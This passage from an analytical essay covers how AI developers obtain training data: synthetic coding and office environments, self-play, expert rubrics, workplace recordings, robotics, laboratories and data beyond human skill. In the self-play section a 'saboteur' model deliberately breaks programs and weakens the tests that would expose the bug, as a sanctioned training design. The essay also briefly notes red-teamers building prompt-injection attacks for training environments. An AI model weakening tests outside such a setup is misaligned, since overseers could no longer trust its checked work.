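Pipelines can also add new bugs to working programs. SWE-smith, a well-known example, alters code to make existing tests fail, so one repository can supply many tasks. The JoyAI-LLM Flash team used it to get more tasks from environments it had already built. Chen and colleagues used real changes because, they argue, artificial bugs lack some of the complexity and unusual problems of real ones.

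### Tasks outside programming

Most office tasks don't come with tests, but agents can often construct tasks whose answers are easy to check. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an earlier DeepSeek model, gives the example of planning a three-day trip from Hangzhou. The traveller can't visit the same city, hotel, restaurant or attraction twice, and the limit on restaurant spending depends on the price of the hotel. Finding a valid plan takes a long search, but a short program can check whether a plan follows the rules.

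To build such a task, an agent in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) collects facts about hotels and restaurants in a database and writes small programs, or tools, to look them up. It then writes an easy task, a solution and a checking program, and revises them until the solution passes. The solution may use only the tools, so a passing solution shows that the task can be solved without direct access to the database. The agent then makes the task harder and repeats the process. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, leaving 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. On a sample of 50 tasks, an earlier version of the model solved 12% at the first attempt, and GPT-5 solved 62%.

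A model can also imitate the tools. One pipeline in *K2-Horizon* starts with only the name of a field, such as flight booking, and maps which tools depend on which. For example, a booking tool needs the flight number that a search tool returns. The pipeline builds each task by following a path through this map, so a task can't require a tool that doesn't exist. Another pipeline turns job descriptions from O*NET, a US database of occupations, into workplace requests. During practice, one model simulates the tools and another simulates the user.

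Simulated tools let a developer practise with a bank's payment system without access to a bank. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that the technical reports on Kimi K2 and several other leading models describe synthetic data as central to training agents, though the companies don't release the data or explain their methods in detail. But a simulated payment system, like a simulated office, contains only problems that the model that simulates it has already learned about.

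DeepSeek's newer pipeline reduces this weakness by using records of real work. Employees and outside partners use the latest model in their jobs and can choose to send back their interactions and complaints. The pipeline imitates the tools that appear in these records and recreates the situations where the model failed. Agents can then quickly build many variations, but someone has to encounter the original problem first.

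### Tasks that models set for themselves

A fixed collection of tasks gets too easy as the model improves. In a method called Absolute Zero, a single model proposes the coding problems it should learn the most from, so no human has to write them. The model then tries to solve the problems, and a Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code, can check the results.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) objects that a model can't learn anything this way beyond what it already knows and what the rules imply. Someone who only experimented with a Python interpreter might master the language, but wouldn't learn how a large payroll program works. The paper's method therefore gives the model real programs. The model first breaks a program and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. The same model then has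 to repair the program so that it passes the original tests, which it can see, without a written description of the bug.

Automatic checks reject bugs that don't work as intended. For instance, the system restores each altered file separately and confirms that this makes at least one failed test pass, so the saboteur can't make a bug look complicated by editing irrelevant files. For valid bugs, the saboteur's reward depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

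reward = 1 − 1.8 × s, if some attempts succeed and others fail

reward = −0.8, if all succeed or all fail

The saboteur gets a reward of −1 for an invalid bug, about 0.78 for a bug that the repairer fixes in one of eight attempts, and 0.1 for one that it fixes half the time. So the saboteur learns to make bugs that are hard but possible to fix, and makes them harder as the repairer improves. Failed repairs also become new bugs, which resemble the mistakes programmers make when a fix goes wrong.

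Wei and colleagues started with a Meta model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real bug reports from Python projects, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Both benchmarks use written bug reports, which the model did not have during self-play. Self-play also produced higher scores than training on human-written bug reports and tests with the same programs and settings.

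People's instructions were still important to this result. When the team simply asked for bugs, the saboteur mostly made trivial one-line changes. It did better when they told it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes. The method removes the need to write tasks, but it still requires real programs that are worth practising on and already installed in containers.

### Copying existing software

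Mechanize proposed another way to use existing software in Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*.

In replication training, the model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new program that behaves identically. To grade an encryption tool, for example, a script could give the original and the copy the same 10,000 files and compare the results. The original supplies the right answer for any input, so nobody has to work it out.

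The proposal addresses a shortage of practice tasks. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about six years of continuous work to finish them. Barnett and colleagues estimated that if developers used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, they would need tasks that would take a person roughly 10,000 years. Existing software could supply much of this work, because large programs take people many years to write.

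However, engineers still have to write tests that cover everything the program does, and Barnett and colleagues expect this to take substantial effort. If the tests leave out unusual files, a copy that fails only on those files will still earn full marks. Programmers also rarely copy software exactly, and practice at following a complete specification won't teach a model to decide what to build. The tasks also can't be harder than reproducing software that people have already written.

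### What the trained models gained

Several teams have measured a model before and after training on automatically built tasks. SWE-bench Multilingual is similar to SWE-bench Verified but covers other programming languages.

| Training | Test | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: imitating 500,000 successful attempts | SWE-bench Verified | About 11 points, from 50.3% |
| The same training | SWE-bench Multilingual | About 15 points, from about 31% |
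| Chen and colleagues: reinforcement learning with a smaller model | SWE-bench Multilingual | About 10 points, to 42.0% |
| Wei and colleagues: self-play | SWE-bench Verified | 10.4 points |

DeepSeek's improvement looks larger but is harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, compared with 54.4% for its predecessor. DeepSeek attributes essentially all the post-training gains to better synthetic data and environments, since it introduced no new training algorithms at that stage. But the new model also had a different architecture and better pretraining data, so the full 19.8-point gain can't be credited to the environments.

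Other results lack a clear starting score. The models trained on the daVinci-Env collection reached 62.4% and 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified and beat models trained on an earlier collection. *QUEST* (2026) reports that a 35-billion-parameter research agent trained on synthetic tasks had the best overall results among recent open-weight agents on eight benchmarks. In *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), a model trained only on 177,375 simulated conversations involving tools scored 60 points on Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service tasks, without reinforcement learning for this purpose.

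Practice in one field doesn't always help in another. When DeepSeek trained a version of V3.2 only on its synthetic general tasks, such as trip planning, the model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on code and search alone didn't improve scores on those benchmarks. A developer therefore can't rely on a huge supply of coding tasks to produce a good office assistant.

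More tasks also bring diminishing returns. In the daVinci-Env experiments, scores kept rising, but each doubling of the data added about the same number of points. If a doubling adds two points, 1,000 times as many tasks would add about 20. Building tasks faster also wouldn't reduce what the developer pays to train on them. At Mechanize's $480 per task, one training run on all 807,693 of Chen and colleagues' environments would cost about $390 million.

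### How much the work still depends on people

In September 2025, Greenblatt thought that AI systems would struggle to build good environments mostly on their own. He guessed that human engineers needed a few days to make a high-quality new type of environment, and that AI systems might be about three years away from doing work of that length reliably. He expected them to help people build mediocre environments first, so the benefits would arrive gradually. Companies could also afford a lot of human work in the meantime. A $1 billion budget would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, or 10 million at $100 each, which he equated to about an hour of a software engineer's time.

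In August 2026, Greenblatt told Dwarkesh Patel that environments had improved since 2024 mainly because companies had learned which ones to build and how to structure them, and because they had used huge amounts of AI labour. He considered both factors more important than the additional human labour. He thought that progress in AI research would have been only slightly slower without the last two doublings of expert data.

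The two statements are compatible because AI systems can do most of the hours of work while people still choose the type of environment and correct its faults. The 2026 pipelines mostly fit this description. However, Greenblatt was giving an informed outsider's impression, and no published experiment directly compares AI and human labour. He suggested an experiment in which a current model would build two post-training pipelines, one with the latest methods and very few human experts, and the other with 2024 methods and many experts. He expected the first to do quite well.

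Patel objected that an input can be essential even if little is spent on it. Oil, for example, is a small share of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. He doubted that anyone could have taught GPT-3.5 to program well without human experts. This is a good objection to judging an input's importance by spending, but it doesn't settle whether *more* experts would speed up the work now.

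Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs thinks they would. He told Transformer that the need for human expertise severely limits the building of environments. His company builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Designing the attacks takes skilled red-teamers, people who attack systems to find their weaknesses, and he said few top ones are available to hire. But one founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't very hard, and that the main difficulty is managing them and checking their work.

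Both sell environments, and they may be describing different markets. Far more people can judge whether a spreadsheet is correct than can invent an attack that a leading model doesn't already resist. Investors, at least, still expect AI companies to buy from specialists. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July 2026 to build training environments (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato, which builds simulated workplaces, raised $16 million in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

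Suppose 20 red-teamers each devise two new kinds of attack a week, or 2,000 in a year of 50 working weeks. If AI agents turn each one into 100 tasks with different documents, websites and instructions, the company has 200,000 tasks to sell. Those tasks still contain only 2,000 kinds of attack, and a model trained on all of them may be unprepared for a new kind. To speed up the discovery of new kinds, AI systems would have to invent attacks as good as the red-teamers' own.

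## Data from human experts and the physical world

To get data from skilled red-teamers and other specialists whose judgement no dataset yet contains, a developer has to pay for their time, because it can't copy them like a program. For data about robots, roads and living cells, it also has to wait for physical events. In both cases, more people or machines working at once can supply more data each month, but they do much less to speed up work in which each attempt depends on the result of the last.

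### How experts' knowledge becomes data

An expert can demonstrate a task, describe what good work looks like, or do the job while a developer records it.

According to Forethought, OpenAI's Project Mercury paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations for training. Recording the bankers' screens would capture their false starts as well as the finished models, but not why they abandoned those attempts unless they explained their reasons aloud.

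Experts describe good work by writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025) gives an example from a medical benchmark that OpenAI released. When a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, the model earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. The benchmark has nearly 50,000 criteria in total. A grading model can then apply each rubric to thousands of attempts without asking the expert again.

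People who write rubrics told Dzieza and Field that it isn't unusual to spend 10 hours or more refining a single one, and people in the industry said that AI labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of them for a training run. At 10 hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, or 500 working years, but 10,000 experts working 20 hours a week could finish them in five weeks. At $100 an hour, the work would cost $100 million. A developer that knows what to ask for therefore mainly needs money and enough experts to fill a large order.

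Working out which tasks the training data should cover takes work in itself. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data company Mercor, said that rubrics for consulting start with a list of every industry that consultants serve, then every type of consulting in each industry, then every type of report. Many jobs have left few public records from which to build such a list. Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), a Chinese profile of Mercor's rival Handshake, gives the example of a petroleum engineer, who combines measurements from a well, old files and specialist software to decide what to do next. To turn this work into training data, Handshake has to find someone who has done the job and learn what it involves. It then recreates the files and software and designs tasks with grading criteria.

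### What the industry spends

No reliable total exists, but investors and industry insiders roughly estimate that AI labs spent over $10 billion on training data in 2025, and that about five companies paid most of it. Spending has since grown quickly. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and that 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, as Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. Handshake's AI business passed $150 million in annualised revenue in November 2025, and by August 2026 its chief executive put it at about $1 billion.

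Chinese labs buy from the same market. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an investigation of the trade within China, reports that a record of a real user's behaviour can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a recording of complex work across several programs for around 10,000 yuan.

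Companies that sell expert data pay most of their revenue from it to the experts. Handshake pays them 60–70% of its AI revenue. Mercor pays them about two-thirds, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the leaked documents. Some experts now earn high rates. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) found recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys. If AI systems did everything else at Mercor for free, and the company charged only what it paid its contractors, its data would cost about a third less. To cut the price further, Mercor would have to use fewer expert hours per item or pay less per hour.

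Mercor seems to expect something like this. It forecasts that its gross margin will rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030, which would leave less than half its revenue for contractors. But the forecast is for investors, and Mercor also plans to sell more evaluation services to ordinary businesses, so the higher margin may not come from making the same data with less labour.

The growth in revenue shows that developers can buy expert hours quickly, but not how much those hours improve the models. Greenblatt doubts that the latest increases mattered much. Garrett Lord, Handshake's chief executive, expects demand to keep growing because each generation of models needs harder tasks. But teaching a model a skill also reduces the need to buy more data for that skill, and Lord's company profits if developers believe that the need for harder tasks outweighs this reduction.

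### Which parts of expert work AI can shorten

AI has already shortened recruitment. According to Contrary Research, every candidate on Mercor's platform completes a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, which reviews the candidate's résumé and asks follow-up questions. Mercor can reuse the assessment for other projects. In early 2024 Scale AI, then the best-known data company, asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. One human interviewer would need 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to interview that many people for 20 minutes each, while an AI system could interview them all in an afternoon.

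Foody says Mercor now spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. This suggests that AI already does much of the company's own work, but the comparison leaves out the contractors, who write the data and receive most of the revenue.

AI can also draft material for experts to correct. A model could probably write most of the 19 criteria for the unresponsive neighbour, since first-aid advice is common online. The doctor would then help most by adding any criteria the model left out. But it is easier to correct a mistake than to notice an omission, so a doctor who only edits drafts may approve rubrics that still lack those criteria. One precaution is to have the doctor list the most important criteria before seeing the draft, though this uses up some of the time saved.

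Automatic checks help with quality, and Handshake is developing a grader called Gandalf to reduce its reliance on people. Buyers also need to check what they receive, because some vendors deliver bad data. Huxiu's investigation describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several layers of subcontractors until the workers' rate was 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the items were carefully labelled and the other 95% were padding. A buyer who inspected only the start of the delivery would have missed the padding, but a random sample of 20 items would probably have contained about 19 bad ones.

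Some buyers go further and train a model on each vendor's data to see whether the model improves, then permanently drop the vendors whose data doesn't help.

The table gives an invented schedule for a large order of rubrics, in days.

| Step | Without AI | With AI | With AI and ten times as many experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit experts | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Agree on standards with a pilot batch | 10 | 8 | 8 |
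| Write the rubrics | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Check them | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Train a test model and fix problems | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 65 | 32 | 25 |

In this example, AI makes the project about twice as fast, and also using ten times as many experts raises the speedup to only 2.6 times. With that many experts, their writing takes one day, and most of the remaining time goes to deciding what good work is and finding out whether the data helps.

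### Recording people at work

Developers could skip much of this design work by recording people in their ordinary jobs. Davidson uses a thought experiment to estimate how long that would take if the whole world cooperated. In each job, 1,000 people record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras for four months:

1,000 people × 4 months = 4,000 months, or about 333 years

Davidson rounds this to 300 years of experience in every job. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* lists 923 occupations, so at 1,000 people per occupation the project would need 923,000 people. Working 40 hours a week for 17 weeks, they would record about 630 million hours. A bonus of $20 an hour on top of their normal pay would cost about $12.6 billion, in the same range as estimated spending on training data in 2025.

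The breadth would be valuable, because AI developers have barely examined most of these jobs. In Mercor's map, only 208 of the 923 occupations have a task with at least five benchmark prompts. These include 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners. The map covers tests rather than training data, but a developer that hasn't tested a model on a job is unlikely to know what data the model needs for it.

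Recording many people at once works well for capturing rare events. If an accountant uncovers a serious fraud once in 50 years of work, recordings of 333 years of work should contain six or seven cases.

Recording people at work is a poor way to capture slow events, because no recording covers more than four months. The cameras might show one lawyer filing a case and another settling a different one, but they would rarely show both a lawyer's early decision and its consequences two years later. Davidson also accepts that some roles would take longer because only one person holds them, and an AI system would have to shadow that person as an apprentice does.

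He also assumes that AI systems will by then learn from as little data as people do. Current methods probably couldn't make good use of the recordings, which Transformer says are likely to be too unstructured.

### Why trial and error takes longer

Tom Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating the job, and acting as a consultant whenever the AI system has a problem. He suspects that developers would need months of this data to start with, that the first round wouldn't work, and that they would then need more time to learn how to use it. He expects many small delays of this kind to stretch an AI takeoff by several years.

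The amount of recording can't be what takes so long. TSMC has more than 80,000 employees, so on Davidson's way of counting they would record over 200 years of experience in a day. The delay comes from what happens between recordings, as a simple formula shows:

total time = rounds × (person-months of recording ÷ people recording + delay per round)

The delay per round is the time it takes to train a model, try it on the job, find out why it failed, and change what the cameras record. If each round needs Davidson's 4,000 person-months, the project takes the following number of months.

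| Assumptions | 1,000 people | 10,000 people | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no delay | 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| One round, three-month delay | 7 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Four rounds, three-month delays | 28 | 13.6 | 12 |
| Four rounds, one-month delays | 20 | 5.6 | 4 |

The first row is Davidson's case, in which ten times as many people finish ten times sooner. With four rounds and three-month delays, they finish only about twice as fast. People could keep recording between rounds, but that wouldn't help if the first round failed because the cameras never showed a machine's settings, since the next thousand hours of recordings wouldn't show them either.

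Davidson and Reed therefore disagree mainly about the number of rounds and the length of each delay, and neither has measured them. AI researchers could shorten the part of each delay spent on training and diagnosis, perhaps a great deal, but they couldn't make a chip factory run faster. A silicon wafer typically spends around three months in an advanced factory, so an AI system that changed an early step might have to wait that long to see the effect on the finished chips. Four such tests in sequence would take about a year.

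Past experience suggests that Reed is right to expect the first round to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor give a medical example in *AI as Normal Technology*. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool took into account whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which is often a sign that the doctor already suspects sepsis. The records looked like good training data, and more of them from the same source would have repeated the mistake. An AI reviewer might well have caught this error, since it was visible in the data, but other errors show up only when people start using a system.

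### Companies that refuse to share

Davidson's estimate also depends on whether companies let AI developers train on their data, which he considers the larger uncertainty. An AI company that trains on one bank's records can sell the resulting skills to other banks, so the first bank loses what set it apart. Companies therefore usually refuse, and Davidson notes that the most successful sales pitch for business AI is currently a promise never to train on the customer's data.

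AI labs have found a partial way around companies' refusal to share data. Zeff (2025), in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, reports that they hire former senior employees of banks, consulting firms and law firms. These people can explain how an experienced banker judges a deal, but they can't supply the bank's files, and their knowledge gradually goes out of date. Foody distinguishes between knowing how people do a task and knowing how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards. Former employees are a good source of general knowledge about a task, but knowledge of a company's own methods mostly stays inside the company.

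Davidson proposes two kinds of deal. In one, the company sells its data outright at a very high price, perhaps for shares in the AI company. He argues that both sides could gain, because skills learned from the data could earn far more across the economy than the company could earn alone. In the other, the AI company uses the data to train a model that works only for the company that supplied the data. That company keeps its advantage, which now comes from the model as well as its staff.

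He finds the exclusive deal more convincing, and it addresses the main reason for refusing. But it also gives up most of the benefit of collecting data in parallel. An insurer with 50 underwriters would need 80 months, nearly seven years, to record the 4,000 months of work that 1,000 people record in four months. The AI system would have to learn the general job elsewhere and use the insurer's data only for what is specific to that insurer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be a common problem. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and for complex tasks AI systems may have to learn it separately in each organisation.

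Either deal could fail for other reasons. Managers may want to keep running their own business or hold out for a better price. They may not trust the AI company to keep its word, and employees may resist training their replacements. Davidson answers that once one company in a competitive industry has adopted AI, its rivals will find it very hard not to follow. He guesses that AI systems will learn to do most of the work in such industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. His argument about competition is reasonable, but it bears more on whether companies will agree than on how soon. Two companies that both want a deal can still spend months negotiating it. Hospitals and public agencies also face less competition, so they would be under less pressure to agree.

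### Robots and simulators

To teach a robot arm to handle objects, a person often operates it by remote control while sensors record its movements and its cameras film the scene. An hour of data takes an hour of that person's time, plus the time needed to put the objects back for the next attempt. A developer can still collect a lot of data by employing many people. The robotics start-up Generalist said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of real manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week, which is the full-time work of about 250 people.

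A simulator can produce movements much faster. In March 2025 NVIDIA announced that it had generated 780,000 synthetic trajectories, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstrations, in 11 hours for GR00T N1, its model for humanoid robots. At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would need about four and a half days to collect as much, so NVIDIA's pipeline was about ten times as fast. NVIDIA could speed it up further with more chips.

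But simulated and real hours are not equally useful for training. NVIDIA's method starts with a small number of human demonstrations and varies them in a simulator, so the 6,500 hours show far fewer distinct ways to do a task than the same number of hours recorded by hundreds of people. If a simulated hour were 1% as useful as a real one, the collection would be equivalent to 65 real hours, which six people could record in the same 11 hours. At 50%, it would take about 300 people. NVIDIA reported that its model performed 40% better with synthetic and real data than with real data alone. The simulated data was therefore a useful supplement, at least in the developer's own tests, but the result doesn't establish how many simulated hours equal one real hour.

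The value of a simulated hour also depends on the task. A simulator can model a rigid block on a table fairly accurately from its shape, weight and friction. Wet glass, cloth and cables are harder, because small errors in the physics can change whether a grip holds. Engineers often vary a property such as friction at random during training, so that the robot learns to cope with a range of values. This works for properties that they know about but can't measure exactly. If the simulator leaves something out, such as a film of soap on the glass, varying the other properties doesn't help, and someone has to discover the omission by watching a real robot drop the glass.

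Better simulators would weaken the case for a slow pace. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan names two kinds of evidence that would count against his view that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop: truly convincing simulations, and skills that transfer well from games to open-ended tasks. A robot maker could test both by training one robot mostly in simulation and another on real demonstrations, then measuring how often each succeeds in homes new to both.

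### Why driving took decades

Self-driving cars have learned through a loop. Better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, where they collected better data, which improved the software. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety limited how far each round of driving could go beyond the last, whereas AlphaZero could lose a million games without hurting anyone.

Statistics make the problem worse, because the most important events are rare. In the United States, roughly one person dies on the roads for every 100 million miles of driving. If an event happens on average once in m miles, the chance of seeing none in n miles is about

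e^(−n/m)

If cars have one fatal accident every m miles on average, the chance of driving n miles without one falls to 5% when n is about three times m. Human drivers average roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death before it could be 95% confident that its cars were at least as safe as the average driver. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 200 miles a day, would take about four years. A fleet of 20,000 would take 75 days, but a company can't responsibly put 20,000 untested cars on the road to find out whether they are safe.

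Minor collisions are much more common than deadly crashes, so they provide evidence sooner, but a self-driving car that rarely has minor collisions could still be bad at avoiding deadly ones. Companies can also keep a person behind the wheel, which makes a larger fleet acceptable but means that every hour of driving takes an hour of someone's time. When engineers change the software substantially, they can't assume that miles driven with the old version show how safe the new one is.

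The same restriction applies, less severely, wherever mistakes have serious consequences. In the conversation with Narayanan, Cotra points out that developers have to wait for real-world data to arrive, and that people may not want to be guinea pigs while a system works out its bugs. An AI travel agent that books the wrong flight in one case out of 50 could learn quickly from a million real bookings, but 20,000 customers would get the wrong flight. Narayanan thinks AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases without hand-written code, but he expects much of this learning to happen inside real organisations, at the speed of their work.

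### Laboratories and slow measurements

Laboratory robots can run far more experiments than people can, but each experiment takes as long as its chemistry or biology requires. For example, a hypothetical laboratory might want an enzyme that works at a higher temperature. Each new variant takes three days to produce and test in cells. The staff test one standard plate of 96 variants a week, use the results to choose the next 96, and reach their goal after ten rounds.

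| Method | Variants per round | Rounds | Time per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 96 | 10 | 7 days | 70 days |
| Robots, same plan | 96 | 10 | 3 days | 30 days |
| Robots, larger batches | 9,600 | 4 | 3 days | 12 days |

The robots work through nights and weekends, which removes the gaps between experiments. Larger batches also reduce the number of rounds in this example, because the laboratory can try many ideas at once. It now tests more than 200 times as many variants per day, but still needs about a sixth of the original time to reach the goal. Even with unlimited robots, each round would take at least three days.

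Larger batches help most when scientists can list the possibilities in advance. If they want to test every combination of eight ingredients, each present or absent, a robot can prepare all 256 mixtures at once. Larger batches help less when the result of one experiment determines what the next should be. AI systems could reduce the number of rounds by choosing more informative experiments, and they could analyse results in minutes, but the cells would still need three days in each round.

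An automated laboratory can quickly build a large set of training data from short measurements, such as how thousands of enzymes behave at a given temperature, but slow measurements will stay scarce no matter how many robots it has. Its data will also be more consistent than results from many separate laboratories, and can include the failed experiments that researchers seldom publish.

Experiments on people have limits that robots don't remove. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some of the most valuable new knowledge, such as the effects of drugs or economic policies, will probably require interaction with people or organisations, and that societies shouldn't let such experiments multiply rapidly for the sake of AI development. According to Transformer, even people who expect very fast AI progress, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accept that some experiments have to run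 one after another. It gives the example of anti-ageing medicines, where an AI system might have to wait 60 years to learn which ones work.

A larger trial can shorten part of that wait. If 2% of participants die each year, a trial with 1,000 people records about 20 deaths a year and needs around 20 years to reach 400. A trial with 20,000 people would record 400 in one year, and might reveal a drug that quickly reduces the risk of death. But by then nobody in the trial would have taken the drug for more than a year. If its benefits or harms appear only after 20 years of use, a larger trial can't show them any sooner. Researchers can look for early signs in the blood instead, but to know which signs predict a longer life, they need data from people who have already been followed for decades.

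## Data for skills beyond the best humans

Hiring more experts can't give a developer examples of work that is better than any expert can do. A former banker can show an AI system how a good banker builds a financial model, but not how to build one better than any banker could. If AI systems matched the best AI researchers, developers would need another source of training data to make the next system better still.

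In his September 2026 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson expects two slowdowns at about this stage. Data quality gets harder to improve once it passes the level of top humans, and models won't have the mass of human writing about new research methods that they had for the old ones. He argues that both would delay a software intelligence explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

### The human-quality ceiling

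Davidson uses "human-quality ceiling" to mean roughly the best data that developers can easily derive from human experts or from things people have built. A skilled undergraduate's demonstration of how to design an experiment is below the ceiling, a top researcher's is close to it, and a superintelligent system's would be above it.

Most past improvements in data quality have brought data closer to this ceiling. Filters remove text that is far below it, and rewriting produces more text close to it. A model that practises by reproducing an existing program benefits from the skill of the programmers who wrote the original. All these methods draw on quality that already exists. Above the ceiling, AI systems have to construct better examples themselves, which takes more time and compute.

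For example, suppose the best engineers can make a program run in ten seconds. A developer can buy that version from one of them. To get an eight-second version, AI systems might have to write and time thousands of candidates.

Training data can exceed the ceiling because experts can set tasks that they can't do themselves. An engineer who doesn't know how to reach eight seconds can still time a model's version and test whether it gives the right answers. Any attempt that passes is better than any demonstration the engineer could have given. Davidson also points out that data in many areas has been approaching the ceiling for some time. If AI progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the ceiling's effect is probably small.

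Even a small effect matters for forecasts that extrapolate past progress, including Davidson's own, because they assume that data will keep improving at the same rate.

### The paradigm tax

Davidson's other slowdown comes from the uneven abilities of AI systems. He considers the moment when an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. By then, he expects the AI systems to be far more numerous, faster and more knowledgeable than the researchers, but still to need much more data to learn something new. They would have learned today's methods largely from human-written text and code, and from RL environments based on human work.

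As AI systems invent new methods, this material becomes less useful. They might replace the transformer, design better programming languages, or reorganise how research is done. A model could therefore match human researchers at working with the transformer but fall behind them with its successor. Discovering an idea also doesn't mean fully understanding it. Davidson notes that we understand general relativity far better today than Einstein did in 1917.

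AI systems could quickly write their own tutorials about a new technique, but the tutorials can't explain when the technique fails if nobody has found that out yet. AI companies could also improve their learning methods so that models need fewer examples, or avoid a new technique until its benefits outweigh the cost of teaching it. Each option slows progress compared with already having the tutorials.

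According to the essay's summary, this "paradigm tax" recurs at roughly the same size because every new paradigm arrives without a body of writing, but according to the main text, it ends once models can master ideas that are absent from human writing. Both could be true at different times. Davidson, who credits the point to the researcher Carl Shulman, expects that AI systems will eventually learn new paradigms much better than people do. Thousands of copies of a model could practise a new technique at once, before any human has had time to build up years of experience with it.

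### How to make data that no human could

One way to get better training data is to let a model work on a problem for much longer than usual. Iterated distillation and amplification is built on this idea. The amplification step gives the model extra time, tools or helpers, and the distillation step then trains it to produce the improved results directly, so that it can do nearly as well without the extra resources. The improved model then gets the same resources, and the cycle repeats.

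When AlphaZero was learning chess, it used its network before each move to explore many possible continuations, which produced a better choice than the network's first guess. Training then moved the first guess towards the search's choice. The next search started from a better guess, so it reached stronger moves.

Long thinking uses a lot of compute. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 5,000 tokens and a long attempt takes 500,000. On a cluster that performs 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second, a model with 100 billion active parameters could write a million ordinary answers in about eight minutes and a million long attempts in about 14 hours. If only one long attempt in 20 were clearly better than the ordinary answer, producing a million improved examples would take nearly 12 days.

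The method also needs a way to check that the longer attempt is better. For AlphaZero, the rules of the game always determined who had won. A model that spends a week revising a business plan may only make it longer or more persuasive, and training on the result would reinforce that.

A newer technique, on-policy self-distillation, applies a similar idea to long working sessions. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) explains how it works. A model that has spent days on a project has built up useful context, such as which approaches failed. A fresh copy tries to solve the same problem without that context, and training moves its predictions towards those of the experienced copy. This gives feedback on every token without a grader. However, the experienced copy must have learned the right lessons, because the training passes on any wrong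 ones too.

Developers can also have many copies of a model divide up a problem. Ryan Greenblatt told Dwarkesh Patel that a model can have many helpers read different parts of a large program and report back. He guessed that an AI system can understand an unfamiliar program in an hour about as well as a person could after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Copies of a model could search several branches of mathematics for a useful connection in the same way. If the copies together solve a problem that one copy can't solve alone, a developer can train the model on their combined work.

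Finally, developers can get more information from each attempt. In reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds or thousands of steps before it receives a single score. Scoring the steps along the way would provide much more information. Davidson thinks this could bring a large one-time gain.

### Evidence from mathematics

Recent progress in mathematics is the best evidence that models can pass the human-quality ceiling. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, in 88 hours. AI systems have also produced hundreds of other important results, some of which leading experts had sought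 unsuccessfully for decades.

Nobody could have paid a mathematician to demonstrate the Navier–Stokes solution, because no mathematician had one. Now that the proof exists, a developer can use it as training data. But the 88 hours don't measure how long such data takes to produce, because they exclude the time spent training the system and any time it spent on problems it failed to solve.

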